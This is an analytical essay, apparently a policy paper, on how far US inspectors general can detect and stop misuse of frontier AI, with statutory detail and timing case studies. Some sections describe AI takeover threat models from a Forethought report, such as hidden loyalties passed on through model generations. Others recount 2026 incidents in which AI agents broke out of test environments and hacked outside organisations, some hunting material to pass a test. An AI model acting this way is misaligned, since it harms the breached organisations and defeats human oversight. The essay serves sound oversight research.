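# Inspectors General and the Limits of After-the-Fact Auditing of Frontier AI

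## What can an inspector general do, and what can it not do?

An inspector general (IG) is an independent watchdog inside a US government agency who audits, inspects and investigates that agency and reports to its head and to Congress. Congress set up the system in the Inspector General Act of 1978, mainly to find fraud, waste and abuse in public programmes. IGs would also be among the few people outside the chain of command with a legal right to look inside a classified AI project. They might therefore help counter misuse of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Misuse here means people with access to such a system using it for an unlawful or unauthorised purpose.

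Suppose the Defense Department runs a classified project using a frontier model that can find and exploit flaws in computer networks. A senior official on the project orders two engineers to have the model break into the email accounts of a senator's staff. No law or court order permits it, but the engineers start that evening.

At this point the department's IG does not know about the order. The Act does not require officials to tell the IG about an order in advance or to wait for an answer, so the IG will hear of it only if somebody complains or an auditor comes across the logs. If one of the engineers complains the next morning, the IG can open an investigation the same day, demand the logs and take sworn statements. If there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law, the IG must report it promptly to the Attorney General. The IG must also tell the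 Secretary of Defense at once if the abuse is serious enough. But the IG cannot countermand the order, cancel the official's access or switch off the model, which are decisions for the Secretary and the managers below.

### The Act and the office

In December 2022 Congress repealed the 1978 Act and re-enacted it as chapter 4 of title 5 of the US Code, so older writing on IGs cites section numbers that no longer apply.

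| Subject | Current section | Former section |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the office | 5 U.S.C. 402 | IG Act, 2 |
| Appointment, supervision, removal | 5 U.S.C. 403 | IG Act, 3 |
| Duties and recommendations | 5 U.S.C. 404 | IG Act, 4 |
| Semiannual reports; seven-day letter | 5 U.S.C. 405(b) and 405(e) | IG Act, 5 |
| Access to records, subpoenas | 5 U.S.C. 406 | IG Act, 6 |
| Employee complaints, ban on reprisals | 5 U.S.C. 407 | IG Act, 7 |
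| Defense Department IG | 5 U.S.C. 408 | IG Act, 8 |
| Urgent concern procedure | 5 U.S.C. 416 | IG Act, 8H |
| Online reporting link | 5 U.S.C. 420 | IG Act, 8M |
| Energy Department IG | 5 U.S.C. 421 | IG Act, 8N |
| Bar on running programmes | 5 U.S.C. 422 | IG Act, 9 |
| Intelligence Community IG | 50 U.S.C. 3033 | National Security Act, 103H |

The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General* and the section after it set the rules for the office. The President appoints the inspector general (IG) of a major department with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. Candidates need integrity and proven ability in a field such as accounting, law, public administration or investigations, though the law does not list computing. Only the agency head or the next officer in rank may supervise the IG, and that supervision is general. Generally, neither may prevent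 the IG from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena.

Under the Act, the President may remove an IG without proving any specific grounds, but must send both Houses of Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days beforehand (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This safeguard did not protect the IGs whom President Trump dismissed in January 2025. Only the President may suspend an IG, normally with 15 days' notice. The suspension can take effect immediately if the President determines that the IG's presence in the workplace poses one of the threats listed in the statute.

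### Records, witnesses and complaints

An IG's strongest power is access to records. Section 406 of the U.S. Code entitles an IG to timely access to all of the agency's records on the programmes the IG oversees. Another law can override that right only if it expressly mentions the IG and limits the access. In the example, the right would cover the project's written orders and its logs of what the engineers asked the model to do.

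An IG has a right to an agency's records but limited power to enforce it. An IG can subpoena documents and electronic data, and a federal court will enforce the subpoena, but IGs may not use subpoenas against federal agencies. If the project's managers withhold the logs, the IG can only report the refusal to the agency head without delay and later describe it to Congress. An IG has more power when a private company hosts the model under contract, because a subpoena can reach the company's own records. The U.S. Code section *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General of the Department of Defense* also lets that department's IG subpoena witnesses, except federal employees, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice.

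IGs have one power that comes close to letting them stop misuse in progress. The Attorney General may authorise them and their agents to carry firearms, execute search warrants and make arrests, including arrests without a warrant when they have reasonable grounds to believe a person is committing a felony. If the break-in to the senator's accounts is a felony, the agents could in principle arrest the official while the model was still running, acting as police on evidence of a crime. They could not arrest someone for a use of the model that broke only an internal rule, and an arrest does not by itself end a process already running on a server.

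All of this depends on somebody telling the IG. The U.S. Code's *Information on websites of Offices of Inspectors General* requires each office to have a link on its homepage through which anyone can report fraud, waste or abuse anonymously. The IG may not reveal an employee's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation, and managers may not retaliate. Because a public web form is unsuitable for classified details, a separate provision lets people disclose them to the IG of an intelligence agency through secure procedures. It treats the disclosure as authorised even if the person lacked clearance for the material.

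How an IG handles a complaint depends on its subject. An investigation concerns suspected wrongdoing by particular people and can end in a referral to prosecutors. An audit examines a programme's spending, performance or compliance with its rules, and must follow standards set by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. An inspection, which many offices call an evaluation, is usually narrower and covers one operation or topic. The engineer's complaint would call for an investigation. An audit or an inspection would suit the question of why two people could point the model at a senator's staff without anyone else noticing.

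### Recommendations instead of orders

The original Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-452* (1978), required IGs to keep the agency head and Congress informed of serious problems, to "recommend corrective action" and to report on progress. IGs still have these duties. They send each recommendation to the agency head and the relevant committees of Congress, and post it online within three days unless secrecy rules forbid publication.

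The agency head then has six months to decide on the findings of an audit report and twelve months from the report's date to complete any action the decision requires. If managers conclude that no action is necessary, that decision itself counts as "final action" under section 405 of the U.S. Code. The IG can record the disagreement in the next semiannual report but has no formal leverage over the agency beyond that. Anything further depends on the agency head, Congress or publicity, which is limited for a classified project.

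The U.S. Code's *Transfer of functions* explains part of this design. An agency head may transfer offices and duties to the IG if they fit the IG's work, but may not transfer "program operating responsibilities". The likely reason is to protect independence, since an IG who ran part of the AI project, or approved each sensitive use of the model, would later have to judge his or her own decisions. The section does not define operating responsibilities, so it is unclear whether a Secretary could give the IG just the power to pause the model. The restriction binds agency heads, but Congress could pass a new law giving an IG more power.

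Inspectors general routinely report to Congress through semiannual reports, which are slow. The IG submits a report to the agency head by 30 April for the six months ending 31 March, and by 31 October for the six months ending 30 September. The agency head then has 30 days to send it to Congress. Congress might therefore not learn of a misuse on 1 October through this channel until 30 May, almost eight months later, even if the IG found it at once.

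### The seven-day letter and the urgent concern

Congress provided two faster routes. Section 405(e) covers "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, abuses or deficiencies. An IG who learns of one must report it to the agency head immediately, and the agency head must send the report to the relevant congressional committees within seven calendar days. The head may attach comments but may not withhold the report, which is commonly called a "Seven-Day Letter" (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

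In the case of the break-in, members of Congress would learn the facts from the letter about a week after the IG had established them. The deadline does not cover the time the IG needs to discover and confirm the abuse, and no one has to suspend the activity during the seven days. The agency head also reads the letter first, which is a problem if the order came from the agency head.

The other route belongs to intelligence staff who want to take a complaint to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* sets out the procedure for an "urgent concern". It works like this:

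1. The employee or contractor submits the complaint in writing, or the IG writes it down for them. If it goes to a designee, such as the IG of the National Security Agency (NSA) acting for the Defense Department's IG, the designee has seven days to pass it on.
2. The employee confirms to the IG that he or she intends to report to Congress. Since an amendment of December 2024, this confirmation starts the clock.
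3. The IG has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends the complaint and the decision to the agency head.
4. The agency head has seven days to forward them to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

The process normally takes at most 21 days from the confirmation, or 28 from the first submission if a designee takes the full week and the employee confirms on the day the complaint reaches the IG, though everyone involved could act within a day. It can take longer if the agency head finds that the complaint would create a conflict of interest for the agency head. The agency head must then return the complaint to the IG, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, for a Defense agency, also to the Secretary of Defense. Each new recipient has another seven days.

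If the IG does not find an employee's complaint credible, the employee may take it directly to the intelligence committees, but must first give the agency head a statement of the complaint, through the IG, and follow the head's instructions for contacting the committees securely. The employee may in any case tell a member of either committee that he or she made a complaint, and when. No court can review what the IG or the agency head does with the complaint.

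The procedure covers only urgent concerns, which are serious or flagrant problems, abuses or violations of law in an intelligence activity, false statements to Congress about such an activity, and reprisals against someone who reported an urgent concern. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count. The engineer in the example could use the procedure if the project sat inside the NSA. An engineer in an ordinary Defense research office could not, and would have to rely on the IG to send a seven-day letter.

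Officials have disputed what counts as an "urgent concern." In the Department of Justice's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), government lawyers advised that a complaint about the President's call with a foreign leader fell outside the definition because the alleged conduct did not relate to an intelligence activity under the Director of National Intelligence, and that the Director therefore had no duty to send it to Congress. Congress later gave IGs sole authority within the executive branch to determine what is an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022). An agency's lawyers can no longer overrule the IG's determination, although the complaint must still meet the definition.

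### Which inspector general would cover an AI project

Which inspector general (IG) has jurisdiction depends on which agency runs the project. The Defense Department's IG would cover a military project, and the Energy Department's IG would cover one at that department's national laboratories. The Central Intelligence Agency has its own IG under section 3517 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Intelligence Community IG, who sits in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, covers programmes within the Director's responsibility. Under the U.S. Code section *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, a high level of classification alone is not a sufficient reason to deny this IG access. However, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence may block certain reviews on national security grounds, and the Secretary of Energy may deny access to nuclear secrets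 and intelligence, provided that Congress receives notice.

Several IGs would have jurisdiction over a joint project. When the Intelligence Community IG and an agency's IG both have jurisdiction, they must quickly decide which of them will act. If they cannot agree even with the help of a forum of intelligence IGs, the decision goes to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the agency, who may also be in charge of the project.

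Congress has sometimes created a special inspector general for a programme of unusual size or risk. The office covers that programme instead of a single department. Separate statutes created special IGs for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (the bank rescue of 2008) and pandemic recovery. Some proposals for a government project to build artificial general intelligence include a similar office. A special IG for AI could follow a project across departments and hire staff solely for that task. It could give orders only if Congress wrote that power into its founding statute.

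### Before, during and after

Oversight can happen at three points in time. An after-the-fact audit begins once officials have taken or carried out a decision. Real-time oversight means observing an activity while it is under way, with the ability to raise an alarm before it ends. Prior approval means that nobody may begin an action until someone outside the operating team has authorised it. Stop power, the legal or technical authority to halt an action, is separate from timing, so a person who watches the model's logs live may not have it.

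Congress gave IGs the task of preventing fraud and abuse as well as detecting it, so critics who sometimes describe them as purely retrospective go too far. Under section 404 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, IGs review proposed laws and regulations that affect their agency, and some examine contracts before the agency awards them. They can also audit a programme before it finishes. For example, the Defense Department's IG could audit the AI project in its first month, find that one official can direct the model without a second person's consent, and recommend a two-person rule. If the Secretary adopted the rule, it might prevent the break-in.

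A review of a running programme can still come after the decision that matters. Auditors who arrive in March to examine the project's access controls may read about an order that the official gave in November. To catch such an order while engineers were carrying it out, the IG's staff would need to see the logs as the engineers worked. The Act leaves open whether "timely access" to records includes a continuous feed, though an IG could ask for one and an agency head could agree. But no provision of the Act lets an IG require officials to seek approval before giving such an order.

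## How quickly can misuse of frontier AI become irreversible?

In the example of the senator's emails, the engineers started in the evening and one of them complained the next morning. By then the model might already have copied the emails. An IG could still help stop further break-ins and bring the official to court, but nobody could undo the disclosure to people who had already read the emails.

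The window runs from the start of a misuse until nobody can undo its main harm. The review delay runs from the same starting point until someone who can stop the misuse receives a finding and acts. A review prevents the main harm only if the delay is shorter than the window.

### Five kinds of misuse

The windows below are rough estimates based on the steps each misuse involves, not measurements.

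| Misuse | The window closes when | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's weights | a copy reaches a computer outside the project's control | Hours |
| Unauthorised cyber operation | the operators have the data or have damaged the target | Hours to days |
| Surveillance of opponents | officials use the material against someone | Days to months |
| Planting a hidden loyalty | the model has shaped its successors or runs systems that can resist removal | Weeks to years |
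| Gradual entrenchment in office | the leader controls the bodies that could remove him or her | Months to years |

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, stored as files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model and strip out its safeguards. A one-terabyte file takes about two and a quarter hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so an official could copy it overnight. Managers can later close the account, trace the transfer and seize any copies they find, but they cannot be sure they have found them all. Even a developer can lose track of its own copies. OpenAI reported that it had shut down a family of research models and locked away their weights by 23 July 2026. Six days later, it had to shut down another saved version it had missed.

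After an unauthorised cyber operation, the victim can change passwords, rebuild servers and shut the intruder out. Backups may restore deleted files. Stolen information is harder to contain, because the victim cannot tell who has read it or where else it has gone.

Surveillance causes harm more gradually. Suppose officials use a model to read the messages of several thousand opposition activists, a job that would otherwise need a large staff. An IG who gets the programme closed in its second month prevents further spying, and a court can order the agency to delete the files. But if officials have already used the files to blackmail a candidate or identify a journalist's source, deleting them does not undo that harm. An election can also make the harm irreversible sooner, if one campaign reads another's plans before the vote.

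A hidden loyalty is a trained tendency to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve the law or the public. An insider might plant it in days, yet it may do no harm for months. Until the model has real influence, developers who know of the loyalty can return to an earlier version and retrain. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), a research report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could seize power, describes how developers could lose that option. In its scenario, the head of an AI project orders an obedient AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models build it into the generation after, and eventually the armed forces deploy a descendant. By then, developers would have to distrust every model in the line. They may have a long time to act before that happens, but according to the report, such loyalties will probably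 be very hard to detect, especially if the project is technically far ahead of its overseers.

Entrenchment is slower still. A leader with exclusive access to the best models could use them to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Courts can strike down measures, legislators can cut off funding and voters can remove the leader, as long as the leader does not control the courts, the legislature or the vote count. According to Forethought, AI systems could keep the new rulers in power indefinitely after a successful takeover.

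### Fewer people who can refuse

An unlawful order normally needs people to carry it out, and any of them may refuse, work slowly or tell someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do this work instead, and that its builders could make it obey one person. A leader would then need few or no human supporters.

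The official in the example needed two engineers, and the IG learned of the break-in only because one of them complained. If the official could give the order directly to an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), there would be no engineer to complain. The agent would also work through the night. Replacing staff with AI can therefore both shorten the window and lengthen the review delay.

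In a less obvious case from Forethought, an AI project replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for wider ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system later obeys an instruction to put a secret loyalty into the next model because the instruction breaks no law, whereas a human engineer might have refused on conscience alone.

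One reply is that taking power still requires time, hardware and cooperation. Somebody has to fund, build and test autonomous weapons and deliver them to the armed forces. Data centres need electricity and repairs. Officers, judges and local officials have to go along with the plan until machines can replace them. All this leaves contracts, budgets and test results that an IG may examine.

The authors conceded much of this in April 2025, writing that the risk depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time, and partly on its deployment in governments and armed forces. They expected full automation to take time and military systems to be tested carefully. But they argued that rivalry between countries could rush deployment, and that a plotter might hack into military systems already in service. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded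 with only a few battalions.

The reply is persuasive about a full seizure of power, which would probably give overseers months or years to respond. It gives little reason to expect more time to stop someone from copying model weights or reading a senator's emails, which require no robots and hardly any allies. These quicker misuses can also prepare for a seizure of power. A leader might need only one night to obtain a copy of the model that makes the plan feasible, even if becoming secure in office would take years.

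### Three incidents in 2026

Companies and governments have published detailed timelines of several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. The agents exceeded their authority during tests, training or research tasks, and no officials were misusing AI. The incidents are relevant to misuse by officials only as evidence of how fast agents work and how long people take to notice.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software flaws, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. On 8 July agents got out to the public internet, and they went looking in Hugging Face's systems for material that would help them pass the test. They ran their first command on one of its servers on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from that server to administrator-level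 access across several clusters (groups of linked machines). The intrusion continued until 13 July.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff received an alert about other suspicious activity. They began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in an OpenAI store. On 20 July, nine days after the first command, staff traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's own agents.

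OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff found that agents were using an internal software server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI later commissioned an outside investigation, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it covered only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the 27 June decision.

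OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July and disclosed the breaches on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the breaches.

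In one of these cases, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's automatic defences removed it after roughly an hour, but 15 computers had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. Even automatic removal, with no human reviewer involved, was too slow to prevent this harm. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest breach. The search of the records was quick, but most of that time had passed before anyone began it.

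The slowest notice concerned Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor".

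Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show where the delays occurred. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. Four weeks later, the company emailed a public address for security tips. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email.

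| Incident | Start | Discovery by the AI company | Notice to the victim | Days from start to discovery | Days from start to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | April | 24 July | 27 July | 85 to 114 | 88 to 117 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 55 | 84 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged they had been free to decide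 whether to tell the authorities. Australia's government has since planned a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

These delays may be a poor guide to an official's misuse. They come only from breaches that somebody eventually found, and the companies held the agents' records and chose to search them. An official who had given an unlawful order would have reason to hide the records or restrict who could see them. But an IG with a complaint from an engineer would know where to look, whereas OpenAI had to search everything. Information Age reported that OpenAI's search of about 50 petabytes was costing more than US$500,000 a day. Without a tip, an IG would need similar computing power, or the agency's help, to search on that scale.

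### A simple model of prevention

A short formula can combine detection, authority and time:

chance of prevention = p × a × Pr(T > D)

Here p is the chance that a review detects the misuse, and a is the chance that someone with authority acts on the finding. T is the window and D is the review delay, so Pr(T > D) is the chance that the window is still open when that person acts. The alert of 27 June is an example of detection without action, because OpenAI's staff saw the agents' activity but nobody stopped the run.

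Nobody knows in advance how long a particular window will be. A simple assumption is that T follows an exponential distribution, in which a window that is still open is equally likely to close on any given day. With a mean window of m days, Pr(T > D) equals e^(−D/m). The table compares this with a window of fixed length.

| Review delay | Exponential, mean 30 days | Fixed at 30 days | Exponential, mean 365 days | Fixed at 365 days |
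|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.97 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 7 days | 0.79 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 37 days | 0.29 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 270 days | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.48 | 1 |

All of these inputs are assumptions. The 37-day delay allows 30 days for an IG to establish the facts and a week for a seven-day letter to reach Congress, and it assumes that someone with authority acts on the day it arrives. The 270-day delay represents a review of about nine months.

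The choice between an exponential and a fixed window matters most for slow reviews. If a misuse becomes irreversible exactly one year after it starts, a 270-day review always finishes in time. If the window is exponential with an average of one year, the same review finishes too late slightly more than half the time, because many misuses become irreversible well before the average. A fixed window suits a plan tied to a known date, such as an election, while an exponential window suits harm that could become permanent on any day, such as when a stolen copy of a model might leak.

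The figures above leave out p and a. Suppose both are 0.5, which limits the chance of prevention to 25 per cent however fast the review is. With a mean window of 30 days and a delay of 37 days, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.29, or about 7 per cent. Cutting the delay to 7 days raises it to about 20 per cent. With a mean window of 365 days, the same cut raises it only from about 23 to 25 per cent. For slow misuses, better detection and a greater willingness to act would help more than a faster review.

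Even a one-day delay is long for the quickest misuses. If the mean window were 13 hours, about the time the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, the probability that the window is longer than the delay, Pr(T > D), would be 0.16 for a one-day delay and about 0.000002 for a one-week delay.

Some of the model's simplifications matter for IGs. Review delays vary, and using the average can understate the value of fast reviews. If half of an office's reviews take 7 days and half take 67, the average is 37 days. With a mean window of 30 days, Pr(T > D) is 0.45, but using the average delay would give 0.29. The values of p and a can also fall together. An agency head who gives an unlawful order to an AI agent bypasses the staff who might report it, and is also the person who would normally act on the IG's finding.

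The formula also treats harm as all or nothing, which fits a stolen model better than surveillance. If a spying programme would do equal harm every day for a year, stopping it after 37 days prevents 90 per cent of the harm, and stopping it after 270 days still prevents 26 per cent.

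## How long do inspector general reviews take, and can they interrupt a decision in progress?

Nine months is a realistic length for an IG's review of a senior official's conduct. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent details of a coming attack in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app, and the department's IG reported on it 262 days later. IG reviews took far longer to appear on the warrantless surveillance programme that President George W. Bush authorised in 2001 and on the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In all three cases the conduct had ended before the review began.

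| Case | Start | IG learned of it | Final report | Days from start to report | What nobody could undo by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless surveillance | 4 October 2001 | August 2002 (NSA's IG) | 10 July 2009 | 2,836 | More than five years of interception |
| Carter Page applications | 21 October 2016 | By 28 March 2018 | 9 December 2019 | 1,144 | About eleven months of surveillance |
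| Signal messages | 15 March 2025 | By 26 March 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 262 | Disclosure of strike times; loss of some messages |

"By" marks the latest possible date, since the IG may have known earlier.

### The surveillance programme

Bush's order let the NSA intercept certain communications into and out of the United States without a court's permission. The agency's IG office wrote in a draft report, which later leaked, that operations began two days after he signed the order (NSA OIG, 2009). The NSA's IG did not learn of the programme for another ten months. Newspapers revealed part of it in December 2005, and its last authorisation expired in February 2007. On 10 July 2008, Congress ordered the IGs of the participating agencies to review the programme. The IGs of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI delivered their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) exactly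 a year later.

An IG with access had many chances to object, because the President renewed the programme about every 45 days. Each renewal came with a terrorist threat assessment signed by the head of US intelligence. According to the five IGs, no Director of Central Intelligence ever withheld his signature. When a draft assessment did not make a compelling case for renewal, the CIA's lawyers asked the analysts for more threat information or revisions.

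The NSA's IG monitored the programme while it ran. His staff checked a sample of the files on surveillance targets to see whether analysts had followed the programme's standards, and found no evidence of intentional misuse. But according to NSA OIG's draft, the IG, like the agency's leaders and lawyers, read the President's order as permitting bulk collection of internet metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when.

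In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the law prohibited this bulk collection. The White House Counsel signed the next renewal in place of the Attorney General, and the NSA continued the collection. After officials at the Justice Department and the FBI considered resigning, the President withdrew the authority on 19 March, and the NSA stopped a week later. A court order restored essentially the same authority in July.

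The interruption therefore came from people whose approval the White House wanted but did not legally need. Former Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told investigators that the signature reassured the NSA and the private companies helping it. The NSA's IG had had access to the programme for a year and a half by then, so lack of time does not explain why he did not stop the collection.

### The FBI applications and the Signal messages

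To monitor Page, the FBI needed approval from a court that hears such requests in secret. The court first granted it on 21 October 2016 and renewed it three times, and the surveillance ended in September 2017. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's IG, opened his review six months later. His office examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews. Its *Review of Four FISA Applications* (DOJ OIG, 2019) identified 17 significant errors or omissions in what the FBI had told the court.

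The press reported the surveillance in April 2017, months before it ended, but an earlier start would not have been enough for a review as long as Horowitz's, which took 621 days. Had he begun on the day of the first court order, he would have finished in July 2018, ten months after the surveillance stopped. He could have interrupted the surveillance only by reporting problems before he finished the review, for instance by telling the department about the first serious error before it applied for the next renewal.

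Hegseth's messages left much less time. At 11:44 on 15 March 2025, he sent launch and strike times to a Signal group that included a journalist the National Security Advisor had invited. The strikes began about two hours later. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General concluded that Houthi forces might have moved or prepared a defence if they had obtained the information (DoD OIG, 2025). They apparently did not obtain it, so the worst harm did not occur.

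DoD OIG accepted that Secretary Hegseth had the authority to declassify the details, but found that he had broken department rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app for official business. Hegseth claimed "total exoneration". *Pentagon Inspector General Report Not ‘Total Exoneration’ for Hegseth* (2025) contrasts that claim with the IG's finding that he had put the mission and US pilots at risk.

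### Where the time goes

The Signal review gives unusually exact dates for the steps between an act and a finding.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Hegseth sends the strike details | |
| 24 March | *The Atlantic* publishes its first article | 9 |
| 26 March | Two senators ask the IG for a review | 2 |
| 30 April | The IG's staff request the messages | 35 |
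| 25 July | Hegseth provides a written statement | 86 |
| 24 September | A department lawyer suggests changes to the finding | 61 |
| 2 December | The IG issues the report | 69 |
| 4 December | The IG publishes a redacted version | 2 |

Learning of the event took at most eleven days, because a journalist had watched it happen and written about it. An IG is unlikely to have the same luck with a classified AI project. The surveillance programme is a closer comparison. Gonzales told investigators that the President personally decided who outside its operations could know about it. For more than a year, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access. Even the CIA analysts who wrote the first threat assessments did not know why the White House wanted the assessments. Such secrecy excludes most of the people who might otherwise complain to an IG.

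Access was a bigger problem in the Signal case. The IG asked for the Secretary's phone, and a senior official refused to hand it over. The department supplied screenshots taken on 27 March, but the chat's settings had already deleted some of the messages. Officials should have copied the records to an official account within 20 days, and the IG did not ask for them until day 46. The department also held a fuller version from the White House but declined to share it, saying the department had not created it. The IG's staff ended up relying on the transcript in *The Atlantic*.

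A slow start can permanently weaken a review as well as delay it. If an AI project kept its logs for only 30 days, an IG who asked for them on day 46 would get no logs from the project's first two weeks.

Interviews take time too, and some witnesses refuse. For the Signal review, DoD OIG questioned ten current and former officials under oath, but Hegseth declined an interview and sent the written statement in July. The IGs who reviewed the surveillance programme interviewed about 200 people, but five senior figures declined or did not reply, including former Attorney General John Ashcroft and John Yoo, the lawyer who wrote the first opinions defending the programme. As a result, the Justice Department's IG could not establish how Yoo came to advise the White House directly without his supervisor's knowledge.

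Agencies then comment on the draft. In the Signal case, the department's lawyer questioned the accuracy of the magazine's transcript and blamed the Secretary's busy schedule for the missing records. He supplied no documents to support this, so the IG printed his comments but left the finding unchanged. Ten weeks passed between those comments and the report, though the IG's staff may have spent part of that time on other work.

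Classification review is the last step. Horowitz gave the Justice Department and the FBI a draft of his findings on the Page applications in September 2019 so that they could mark classified passages, and he published the report twelve weeks later. The public waited much longer for the full surveillance report, which was classified in its entirety in 2009 and partly declassified in April 2015, according to DOJ OIG (2015). After a lawsuit by *The New York Times*, the office released further passages in its *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016). Members of the relevant congressional committees had received the classified report in 2009. Classification review mostly delays publication, so it need not delay a warning to someone with a security clearance.

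Long reviews seem to be common in at least some offices. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found in 2021 that more than half of the audits and inspections the Homeland Security Department's IG completed in fiscal year 2020 had taken over 18 months, up from less than a tenth in 2017. The increase shows that such work can be done in less than 18 months and that an office's speed depends partly on its management.

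### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

The best-known case of an IG raising an alarm while a decision was still in progress began with a phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on 25 July 2019. Trump asked Zelensky to look into Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election, and Biden's son. At the time, Trump's administration was withholding about $391 million in security aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine.

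| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | An intelligence official files a complaint about the call with Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community IG |
| 26 August | Atkinson judges it a credible urgent concern and sends it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence |
| 28 August | Politico reports that the administration is holding back the aid |
| 2 September | Maguire's seven days to send the complaint to Congress run out, and he does not send it |
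| 3 September | Justice Department lawyers advise that he has no duty to do so |
| 9 September | Atkinson tells the House and Senate intelligence committees that a complaint exists; three House committees announce an investigation into pressure on Ukraine |
| 11 September | The administration releases the aid |
| 25 September | The intelligence committees receive the complaint |
| 26 September | The House Intelligence Committee publishes it |

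Atkinson took all 14 days the law allowed, and the complaint then reached Congress 23 days late. Congress learned that the complaint existed only because Atkinson wrote to the committees himself after Maguire withheld it.

The administration released the money two days after that letter, and the IG's actions may have prompted the release. According to press reports, White House lawyers told Trump about the complaint in late August, so he had reason to expect that Congress would hear of it. Releasing the aid first would have made the affair look less serious.

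Other explanations fit the dates equally well. Atkinson's letter did not describe the complaint, so it gave the committees no new facts about the aid. Politico had already reported the hold. Senators from both parties were pressing the White House to release the money, and a Senate committee was due to consider an amendment about the aid on 12 September. The government's authority to commit the Defense Department's share of the aid expired on 30 September. The three House committees had based their investigation on public reporting and what they already knew about contacts with Ukraine. The White House gave a different explanation, saying that Trump had been concerned about corruption and how little European countries were contributing.

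The IG's process probably added to the pressure, and the earlier step on 26 August may have mattered more than the letter, because it led the White House to learn of the complaint. But the aid might well have gone out in mid-September without any complaint. The case is good evidence that an IG can warn about a decision before it becomes final, but much weaker evidence that the warning will change it.

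The release came too late for the Defense Department to commit all of its $250 million share by 30 September. About $35 million was left over, and Congress had to extend the deadline. If the administration had held the money for another three weeks, most of the $250 million could have lapsed.

### Audits of projects still under way
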